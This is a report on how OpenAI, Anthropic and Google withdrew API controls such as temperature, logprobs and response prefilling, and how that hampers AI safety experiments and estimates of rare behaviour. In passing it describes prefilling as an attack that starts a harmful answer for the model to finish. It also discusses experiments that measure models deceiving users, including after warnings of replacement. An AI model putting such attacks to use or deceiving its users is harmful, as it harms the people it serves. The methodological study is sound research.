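# Loss of sampling controls, system prompts and response prefilling in model APIs: effects on AI safety experiments

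## What the request controls do and why experiments use them

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that run large language models sell access to them through APIs. Outside software sends text to the company's servers and receives the model's reply. A request can also include settings, called request controls, that change how the model generates its reply. For example, they can set how much chance enters the choice of each word, or how long the model reasons before it answers. Software developers use request controls to get answers in a fixed format and to make products behave predictably, and safety researchers use them to run experiments.

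An AI safety experiment might measure how often a model deceives its user, or test whether it has information that it will not normally reveal. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the experimenter controls every step of generation. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models are closed, so outside researchers can run only the experiments that the API's settings allow. The range of settings has been shrinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a program that sets a temperature or begins the model's reply for Claude Haiku 4.5 can get an error when it is switched to the model's successor, Claude Haiku 5.5.

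### The parts of a request

The simplest request in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, contains the name of a model, a limit on the length of the reply, and a list of messages. The limit is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about four characters long, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*.

Each message has a role, either "user" or "assistant" (the model). By default the API keeps no record between requests, so the program resends the whole conversation each time, with the user's newest message at the end. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore invent a history in which the model agreed to something, made a mistake or took a side.

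The system prompt gives the model standing instructions for the conversation, such as a role to play, a goal or rules to follow. Anthropic provides a separate field for it. In OpenAI's chat completions API, a "developer message" does the same job for o1 and later models. The reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes it as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user sends. Researchers can run a simple controlled experiment by changing only the system prompt. For example, they can add a sentence warning that the company will soon replace the model, then compare what happens with and without it.

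Newer models also generate reasoning before the visible answer. Some earlier reasoning models let the user set an exact token budget for it, while later ones offer reasoning effort, a coarse setting for how much the model thinks. The reply has a part for this reasoning, called a thinking block, which may contain the full text, a summary or nothing.

The reply contains the generated text, the reason generation stopped, and a token count. Most of the tokens counted can be hidden from the user. In one example, Anthropic asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the Latin for ant, offers three lettered options, and uses the system prompt to request only the letter. The model returns an empty thinking block and then "C", but the count is 32 output tokens, nearly all of them hidden reasoning.

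### How a model picks the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

The temperature, T, enters in that formula. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

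p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' probabilities and a high one narrows them, without changing the tokens' order. The first token is 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5 but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. The least likely token gains most from a higher temperature, becoming almost twelve times as likely between the top and bottom rows of the table, so a researcher looking for unusual behaviour might raise the temperature. The maximum depends on the provider. Anthropic set the default at 1.0 and allowed only values from 0 to 1,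 so Claude users could never choose the temperature in the bottom row. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit each time, which is called greedy sampling.

Two other sampling parameters, top_k and top_p, exclude the least probable tokens. With top_k, the draw includes only the k most probable tokens. With top_p, it includes tokens in descending order of probability until their total reaches p. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top_p of 0.5 admits the first two and excludes the third. In the table's middle row, a top_k of 2 or a top_p of 0.9 would also remove the third token, leaving the other two with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. This affects counts of rare events, because a behaviour that starts with an excluded token cannot appear at that step, however many times the researcher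 repeats the request.

Logit bias is more targeted. OpenAI describes it as changing the likelihood of tokens that the user specifies, which it does by adding a number to their logits before sampling. In the example, adding 2 to the third token's logit would raise its probability at T = 1 from 0.09 to 0.42, equal to the first token's new probability. Adding a large negative number effectively bans a token.

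A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. Requesting logprobs does not change how the token is drawn. At T = 1, the three tokens have logprobs of about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between these figures equal the gaps between the logits, so a researcher can put the logprobs back into the formula and calculate the effect of any other temperature at that step. One request can thus reveal a 9 per cent chance that the researcher would otherwise have to estimate by repeating the request many times. The information is partial because an API returns only the most likely tokens at each step (up to 20 on Google Cloud), and because each logprob covers a single token rather than a whole course of action.

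### Temperature 0 and repeatability

Hosted models did not always give identical answers to the same request at temperature 0, even when the provider accepted the setting, although greedy sampling is deterministic in theory. Anthropic warned users that results at 0.0 would not be fully deterministic, and Google Cloud calls them mostly deterministic. Google also offers a seed, a number meant to make the random draws the same when a request is repeated, but promises only its best effort.

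Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Computing a model's logits involves many such additions, so the logits can also vary with the order.

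Rounding would have the same effect on every run if the numbers were always added in the same order. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits at quiet and busy times. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, the top token can change, and all the text after it then builds on a different choice. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data and got results that were identical to the last bit. For ordinary text generation, they reject the more common explanation that results vary because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

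To measure how this affects a model's answers, they also sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the usual routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The deterministic software was slower. In a speed test on a smaller Qwen model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the fastest deterministic version took 42.

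This result comes from one prompt on one model, and outsiders cannot inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic batch their requests. But it fits the providers' own warnings, and it suggests that temperature 0 was most useful for short outputs. At that setting, a one-token multiple-choice answer would usually be the same on every run, while a transcript in which a model takes hundreds of steps would often differ, because each step depends on the last. Researchers who can no longer set the temperature to 0 have lost a way to greatly reduce random variation, but hosted models never guaranteed exact repetition.

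Greedy sampling also biased what researchers observed of a model. In the three-token example, it returns the first token every time, so a researcher who sampled only at temperature 0 would never learn that the second token has a 24 per cent chance under the default setting.

### Prefills and inserted turns

A prefill is text that the user writes as the opening of the model's current reply. Anthropic recommended prefills in an older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, for enforcing a format such as JSON, skipping preambles and keeping the model in character during role play. The question about ants is an example of enforcing a format. On Claude Opus 4.5, which still accepts a prefill, Anthropic ends the list of messages with an assistant message that reads "The answer is (" and limits the reply to one token. The model returns only the letter C. An instruction in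 the system prompt usually gets the same letter, but Anthropic notes that it does not guarantee how the reply starts, so the program has to check.

Prefilling works because the model computes each token from all the tokens before it, and treats them the same way whether they came from the user or the model. If the sequence stops in the middle of an assistant message, the most likely next token continues that message. For example, if a quiz answer stops after an opening bracket, the most likely next token is a letter.

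The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A prefill fixes the first few tokens, so an experiment that uses one measures only the probability of the rest given that opening. As an invented example, suppose a model opens its answer with "Sure, here is" once in 1,000 tries, and outputs a secret four times in five after that opening. With the opening prefilled, the secret would appear in 80 per cent of runs. Without the prefill, the model would open this way and then output the secret in only 0.08 per cent of runs. The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that the model has access to the secret, but a poor guide to how often a user would hear it.

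An inserted turn resembles a prefill, but it is a complete earlier assistant message that the model did not write, followed by a new user message. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used both on the same harmless question, a choice between indie games and blockbuster games. Without either, Claude Opus 4.5 chose indie games. For the prefill, the researchers wrote roughly the first 25 words of a reply praising blockbusters, stopping mid-sentence. For the inserted turn, they wrote a finished answer in favour of blockbusters, then added a user message asking for one final choice.

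With the prefill, the model had to continue an unfinished sentence. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, it completed the praise before saying that it would lean towards indie games. With the inserted turn, it began a new reply and named indie games almost at once. A new reply can open in any way, including with a refusal or a change of mind, whereas a prefill fixes the opening. Neither method forces the model to continue in the direction it was given. Some models can also tell that the words in their context were not their own, an ability that Wang and colleagues call prefill awareness.

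On the Claude models that accept a prefill, the API disables thinking whenever a request contains one, even if the request turns thinking on. When an experiment compares prefilled and ordinary replies, the two may therefore differ in reasoning as well as in their opening words.

### What the controls contribute to an experiment

Researchers use some of the controls to keep conditions constant. To test whether a warning in the system prompt makes a model more honest, they should keep the temperature, reasoning effort and earlier messages the same with and without the warning. Any of these can also be the factor under study. For example, a researcher can keep the prompt constant and raise the reasoning effort to see whether more reasoning leads to more deception. Prefills and logit bias can force an answer into a form that a program can score, and logprobs then show how close the decision was.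 To study behaviour that a model rarely shows by default, the researcher can raise the temperature, or use a prefill to start the model at a point it would seldom reach unaided.

Wang and colleagues needed several of these controls in a single study. They began with 1,527 two-way questions like the one about games and asked each in seven paraphrases, with a prefix that forced a choice. To get a fixed baseline, they kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. They then varied only whether the planted text argued for or against the model's preference. They turned reasoning off unless the planted text was itself reasoning. When they asked a model whether earlier words were its own, they allowed only two answers, "me" or "not me".

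This experiment could also include only models whose APIs accepted a prefill, whatever the models' abilities. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported this kind of tampering on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Eight of those had enough stable preferences to stay in the main experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, which does not accept a prefill, appears only in a separate part of the study, where the researchers asked models whether the earlier assistant turns in transcripts of coding tasks were their own.

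## Which controls were withdrawn, when, and for what stated reasons

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first Claude model to reject prefills, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply. Anthropic announced the restriction in one sentence of that day's release notes. OpenAI had begun blocking temperature changes on its reasoning models more than a year earlier. By October 2026, the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users set the temperature or prefill replies.

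### OpenAI

OpenAI's restrictions go back to o1, its first line of reasoning models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists temperature, top_p, logprobs and logit bias among the parameters that reasoning models do not support, on a page covering models back to the December 2024 version of o1. GPT-5 brought the same limits to OpenAI's main model line in August 2025. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported an "Unsupported parameter" error when they set the temperature to anything other than 1, the default.

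OpenAI introduced other controls at the same time. Its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* covers a verbosity setting for the length of answers, a "minimal" reasoning effort that uses few or no reasoning tokens, and an option to make tool calls follow a formal grammar. None of these changes how the next token is drawn or shows that token's probability.

In November 2025, OpenAI added a reasoning effort of "none" with GPT-5.1, and at that setting the API again accepted temperature and returned logprobs. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 worked the same way. A researcher could therefore vary the temperature or let the model reason, but not both in one request. If a model deceives its user only after reasoning about the situation, an experiment at effort "none" will miss the deception at every temperature.

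Some of the newest models no longer offer this option. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and requests for logprobs unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, do not. A researcher who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore loses both temperature control and logprobs.

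### Anthropic

Anthropic removed its controls in stages. In February 2026, it removed prefilling from Opus 4.6 and deprecated exact thinking budgets, which still worked on that model but were due for removal. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was the first to return an error for any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k. Opus 4.8 did the same in May and Sonnet 5 in June.

Reasoning became compulsory over the same months. On Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, users cannot turn thinking off, and both prefills and exact thinking budgets cause an error. Opus 5, released in July, lets users turn thinking off only if effort is set to "high" or lower. Opus 5.5 removes that option, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers who used to disable thinking to choose a lower effort.

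On 20 August Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Python SDK, the library for calling its API, and removed the three sampling parameters from the functions that send messages. The change also affects work on older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which still accepts a temperature. To set one, a researcher has to keep an older version of the library or bypass its standard arguments.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, also lost forced tool use. Some experiments give a model tools, such as functions for sending an email or deleting a file, and record which one it uses. A request could previously require the model to call a particular tool or any one of them, but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 return an error for both. Anthropic suggests explaining in the prompt when the tool applies, but the model can still answer in text.

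Control over system prompts, by contrast, has expanded. Since the release of Opus 4.8, experimenters can add a system message partway through a conversation, for example to announce a change of rules after the model has started a task.

### Google

Google first advised against changing the temperature and later removed the setting from its own interface. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced a thinking level, Google's version of reasoning effort. Users could still set a temperature, but Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0. The setting disappeared from the interface with Gemini 3.5 Flash, though users in a forum discussion, *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, reported that they could still change it through the API.

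The larger change came with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. techdevnotes (2026), a site that logs changes to developer documentation, dates it to 21 July 2026. Google deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k, which these two models ignore, and said that future generations would return an error for requests that contain them. A request that ends with a prefilled model turn already returns an error. Google applies these changes to all later Gemini models. It also tells developers to remove candidate_count, a setting for requesting several replies to one prompt, which no Gemini 3 model supports.

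Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instructions to remove sampling parameters and prefills. That model also lacks the "minimal" thinking level, so its lowest level is "low". Google (2026) made Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, generally available on 13 October.

### The controls model by model

The table shows models from before and after the main changes. The temperature and prefill entries for Gemini 4 Argon follow from the rule Google announced in July for all later models. Those for Opus 5.5 follow from Anthropic's earlier restrictions, which it did not list as lifted for Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

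| Model and release | Temperature | Logprobs | Prefill | System prompt | Reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0 to 1 | Not offered | Accepted, with thinking off | Yes | Thinking optional |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 to 1 | Not offered | Error | Yes | Effort; exact budget deprecated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Error unless default | Not offered | Error | Yes, also mid-conversation | Effort; thinking can be off |
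| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Error unless default | Not offered | Error | Yes, also mid-conversation | Effort; thinking always on |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Only 1 | Error | Model starts a new reply | Yes, as developer message | Effort, from "minimal" up |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Only at effort "none" | Only at effort "none" | Model starts a new reply | Yes, as developer message | Effort, from "none" up |
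| GPT-6.1 Terra (2026) | Only at effort "none" | Only at effort "none" | Model starts a new reply | Yes, as developer message | Effort, from "none" up |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Unsupported | Unsupported | Model starts a new reply | Yes, as developer message | Effort, from "low" up |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Adjustable; 1.0 recommended | No removal announced | Depends on endpoint | Yes | Thinking level |
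| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Ignored | No removal announced | Error | Yes | Thinking level |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Ignored or error | Outside the July rule | Error | Yes | Thinking level |

All three companies still accept a system prompt on their newest models, but a provider can add instructions that the experimenter does not see.

### Errors

An API can reject a request that uses an unsupported control, usually with error code 400, which means the request was invalid. The experiment stops, and the error message generally identifies the field that caused the problem. The researcher loses time, but the error cannot distort a result because the rejected request produces no output.

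In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user who requested logprobs from GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "none" kept getting code 500, which signals a server fault. The user could not tell whether OpenAI had withdrawn the feature or it had broken. Another user tested several models and found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed on any request for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. This looks more like a bug than a policy, but a researcher who hit the error in the meantime might have dropped the measurement permanently.

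### Ignored settings

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a request with a temperature of 0 but ignores the setting and returns an ordinary reply. This is especially dangerous for an experiment because the data look valid, and the researcher can wrongly report that they were sampled at temperature 0.

Suppose that two models both have the probabilities from the three-token example (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) at the default temperature, and that the second token begins a lie. A researcher requests temperature 0 from both. The older model applies the setting and always picks the first token. The newer one ignores it and picks the second token in 24 per cent of runs. The researcher would report that the older model never lies and the newer one lies about a quarter of the time, although their probabilities are identical.

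A researcher who tests one model at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 might find the same rate of deception each time and conclude that temperature has no effect on it. But if the API ignored the setting, all three runs used the same temperature, so the results don't show whether temperature affects deception.

On Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, custom values for temperature, top_p and top_k have no effect, but custom frequency and presence penalties, which discourage the model from repeating itself, cause an error. A researcher who sees the API reject a penalty could reasonably but wrongly assume that it would also reject a custom temperature.

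Users of OpenAI's models have had similar doubts. One contributor to the logprobs discussion recalled that the API used to reject any top_p other than 0.98. When it began accepting other values, the contributor could not tell whether OpenAI was applying or discarding them. In a blog post about Google's change, the software developer Schmalbach points out that a successful API call does not show whether a setting took effect. The researcher has to test the output.

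One such test is to ask for a random noun 50 times at temperature 0. Replies that short should be nearly identical, judging by the Thinking Machines experiment, so if they vary widely, the setting probably has no effect. The test is less reliable when the model reasons first, since long hidden reasoning can vary even at temperature 0.

### Differences between endpoints and hosts

The controls a researcher can use may depend on the endpoint, which is the address to which a program sends its requests. A company may run several endpoints for the same model, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host models. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) found that Google's native endpoint no longer accepted prefills for Gemini 3, although its OpenAI-compatible endpoint still did. They also found that OpenAI's endpoints ignored prefills and started a fresh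 reply.

Their account of Gemini 3 also conflicts with Google's, which dates the end of prefilling to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A paper that identifies its prefilled model only as "Gemini 3" therefore omits information needed to repeat the experiment.

Documentation also differs between hosts. Microsoft's Azure documentation lists temperature and logprobs as unsupported on reasoning models. It makes no exception for reasoning effort "none", although the same page lists that setting for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Either Azure is stricter than OpenAI's own API or the list is out of date, and only a test would show which. One explicit difference for Opus 5.5 is that Amazon's Bedrock service accepts an older version of the computer-use tool, which Anthropic's own API rejects.

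Using tools can further restrict the choice of endpoint. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses API. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can also call them through the older Chat Completions API, but only with reasoning effort set to "none". If a researcher tests Luna as an agent through the older endpoint and Astra through the newer one, the two runs will differ in reasoning as well as in model. Account age can also matter, because Anthropic by default rejects some edits to conversations that contain Opus 5.5's reasoning, but only on accounts created since 31 August 2026.

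### The reasons that providers give

Providers have explained only some of these changes. In its release notes, Anthropic gives no reason for refusing prefills on Opus 4.6, or for refusing non-default sampling parameters on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

Google discouraged changing the temperature on grounds of output quality, warning that values below 1.0 could make Gemini 3 repeat itself in loops or perform worse. This is a sensible warning for product developers but a weaker reason to take the setting away from researchers, who can detect and report loops and may want to study how a model behaves under poor settings. The warning also concerns low temperatures, whereas a researcher looking for rare behaviour would want a high one. Some users dispute it even for ordinary use. One contributor to the Gemini 3.5 Flash discussion argued that the model is unsuitable for long chats without a lower temperature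 and top_p, but gave no measurements.

Providers also present newer controls as replacements. Google suggests a system instruction with explicit rules for developers who want more predictable output, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends the thinking level or a structured format. Schmalbach objects that neither an instruction nor a format has been shown to recreate the probabilities the old settings produced, and that Google does not claim they do. This objection matters more for research than for most products. A required format can guarantee that a model answers either "comply" or "refuse", but the model still picks one at random, with a probability the researcher cannot see or change.

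Anthropic says it blocks attempts to extract hidden reasoning in order to protect against copying. When it released Fable 5, it added a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction" and tied it to the terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or duplicating the model's outputs. Microsoft warns Azure customers that trying to extract raw reasoning, other than through the official summaries, may break its acceptable use policy and lead to restrictions or suspension. A competitor could train its own model on the reasoning text, but a safety researcher might need the same text to find out whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a deliberate choice. A filter that checks only the request cannot easily tell these purposes apart. Anthropic does not cite copying as a reason for the loss of prefilling or temperature.

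Other explanations come from outsiders. Preventing misuse is a plausible reason for refusing prefills, because an attacker can write the start of a harmful answer and let the model finish it. Brůna and colleagues argue that the provider's software must stop attackers from controlling the model's side of the conversation. This supports the restriction but does not establish why Anthropic or Google adopted it. Refusing prefills from everyone also prevents researchers from using them to measure how well a model resists such attacks. Providers could avoid this by letting approved testers use prefills.

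Forum users guessed that OpenAI fixed GPT-5's temperature to keep the reasoning stable, or because the model adjusted its own sampling to the task. OpenAI confirmed neither guess in that discussion. Another user complained that many applications depend on more deterministic answers.

Anthropic may also have a technical reason for not bringing prefilling back, though it does not explain why the company removed the feature when it did. On older Claude models a prefill switches thinking off, so prefilling does not suit a model that always thinks before it replies. But Opus 4.6 refused prefills four months before Anthropic released Fable 5, which has compulsory thinking, and Opus 4.8, released between the two, could still run without thinking.

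### The retirement of older models

Researchers can avoid the new restrictions by testing older models, but only while providers keep those models running. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from its API on 19 February 2026, two weeks after it released Opus 4.6. It then retired Claude Haiku 3 in April, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June, and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. All six predate the ban on prefills. Anthropic recommended Opus 5 as the replacement for Opus 4.1, so a laboratory that followed the advice could no longer use its old protocol.

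Researchers need these older models for bridging studies as well as for repeating past experiments. In a bridging study, they run an old protocol and a new one on a single model that supports both, to measure how far the results differ. A bridging study of prefilling therefore requires a model that accepts prefills. Anthropic announced the last two rounds of retirements about two months ahead, which left little time to design such a study from scratch.

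Haiku 3.5 stayed available on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud after Anthropic retired it from its public API. Researchers can also apply for continued access to most of the retired models through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. That access depends on Anthropic's approval, which makes it harder for an unaffiliated researcher to check a published result.

According to techdevnotes, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users since September 2026 and directs new projects to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Laboratories that have already used the older models can therefore continue experiments that new groups cannot repeat.

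On 8 October Google also deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Users had still been able to change the temperature on 3.5 Flash. Google now sends requests for 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a researcher who reruns an old script for 3.7 Flash might mistake a difference between the two models for a change in 3.7 Flash's behaviour.

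## Measuring behaviour with a fixed temperature and no token probabilities

When an API doesn't let researchers set the temperature or request logprobs, they can still estimate how likely a behaviour is by sending the same request many times at the default setting and counting how often the behaviour occurs. This takes many more calls than the methods it replaces, and it can't reproduce a few of the old measurements.

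### What the old settings measured

Researchers mostly used temperature 0 to reduce noise. As late as March 2026, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics, used it on closed models to keep random sampling from adding variance to the answers. Anthropic's API rejects temperature 0 on Claude Sonnet 5. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, but the setting has no effect, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The setting also has no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

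Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much noise the default adds. The study put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a grading model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed between seeds for an average of 7.8 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single reply was one of the five.

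A higher temperature does not necessarily produce more harmful replies. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 per cent, perhaps because the replies became less coherent. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a higher temperature weakens refusals, but its finding covers prompts that a model refuses under greedy sampling, where any change has to be away from refusal. On prompts where the greedy reply complies, extra randomness can produce refusals, so the average compliance rate across all prompts can rise or fall. No fixed correction will convert an old result at temperature 0 into one at the default temperature, so a researcher comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 should run the older model again at temperature 1.

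One advantage of repeated sampling is that averaging over many replies reduces noise without changing the expected score, whereas lowering the temperature changes that score (Wang 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Repeated sampling also measures how often users would see the behaviour in a product that uses the default temperature.

Temperature sweeps are harder to replace. A sweep shows whether a behaviour appears at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely token at each step, or is an unlikely continuation that appears only at high temperatures. If the API permits only one temperature, researchers can measure the behaviour's rate only at that setting. Paraphrasing the prompt also varies the outputs, but it tests the effect of wording rather than of temperature.

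Measuring a token's probability takes far more calls without logprobs. In the three-token example, estimating the third token's 9 per cent chance to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3,150 calls if a researcher counts samples, whereas logprobs gave the probability in one call. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) presents repeated sampling as an acceptable but less efficient fallback for closed models.

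Rough estimates are good enough for some purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another, which mainly requires ranking many texts by their probability. On the open-weight model OLMo-7B, the correlation was 0.71 with one sample per text and 0.92 with 16. But 16 samples of a single text give an estimate in steps of about 6 percentage points, which is too coarse to measure a rare behaviour.

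### How many samples a rate requires

If a behaviour has probability p on each run, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the researcher needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 29 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

The cost depends on the length of each run. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, and half that for batch requests, which it processes with a delay. At the full price, 2,995 replies of 500 tokens each cost about $30, while the same number of agent tasks using 100,000 output tokens each costs about $6,000.

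The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate when a researcher sees no cases. If none appear in 300 runs, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99 per cent (roughly 3/n, where n is the number of runs). The result therefore does not rule out a rate of 0.5 per cent, which would cause 5,000 failures in a million uses.

When the count is above zero, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact limit from the binomial distribution. For example, three cases in 300 runs give an observed rate of 1 per cent and an upper limit of about 2.6 per cent. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of whether teachers can protect exercises against AI cheating, uses counts and this method whenever an API's probabilities are missing or do not match how often the model returns each answer.

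Comparing two conditions takes more runs than detecting a behaviour. To tell rates p1 and p2 apart at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of success (80 per cent power), each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)^2

Suppose a model deceives its user in 5 per cent of runs, and in 8 per cent when the system prompt warns that the company will replace it. Confirming this difference takes about 1,055 runs per condition. If the warning raised the rate to only 6.5 per cent, confirming the increase would take about 3,770. Many experiments with expensive agent tasks have far fewer runs, so they may find no significant difference even when the effect is large enough to matter.

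### Behaviours too rare to count

When a behaviour is very rare, counting it directly is imprecise as well as expensive. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) drew 1,048,576 samples to get a reference value of 0.0000124 for the probability of a toxic output. That corresponds to 13 cases, so the standard error is more than a quarter of the estimate.

Low rates of harmful answers matter because companies deploy models at enormous scale, and small tests can miss them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. For Phi-4, the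 figure rose from 1.0 to 27.1 per cent. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B also swapped places in the ranking after about 1,000 answers per request.

These totals depend heavily on the automatic grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Anyone who repeats this experiment on a closed model should check the flagged answers by hand, especially for requests with only one or two flagged answers.

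Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as under the original, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about that size from 500 samples.

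Researchers cannot use this method on a closed model because they cannot alter its activations or see the token probabilities needed for the correction. A system prompt could also make the model more willing to answer harmfully, but without token probabilities, researchers cannot convert the higher rate of harmful answers back into the original rate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by searching over prompts instead of replies. The method uses a second language model to define a random distribution of prompts, then concentrates testing on prompts that produce increasingly severe results. Methods of this type split a rare event into more common steps. If 1 prompt in 10 passes a first threshold of severity, 1 in 10 of those passes a higher one, and 1 in 10 of those passes the highest, then 1 prompt in 1,000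 passes all three. Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of severe resource consumption in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

Their figure is the probability under an artificial distribution of prompts. It allows a fair comparison between models but is little help in estimating how often real users would encounter the behaviour. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, so it would suit the length of a reply better than a yes-or-no question such as whether the model reported its user to the police, which has no obvious intermediate steps.

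Researchers can also forecast rare behaviours from a smaller set of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each of many queries would produce a given behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Without logprobs, however, a researcher has to estimate each query's probability by repeated sampling, which makes the data behind the forecast noisier. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts from estimates of how likely one particular failure is. Its method for making those estimates uses internal activations, so it can't be used on closed models.

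### More prompts or more samples per prompt

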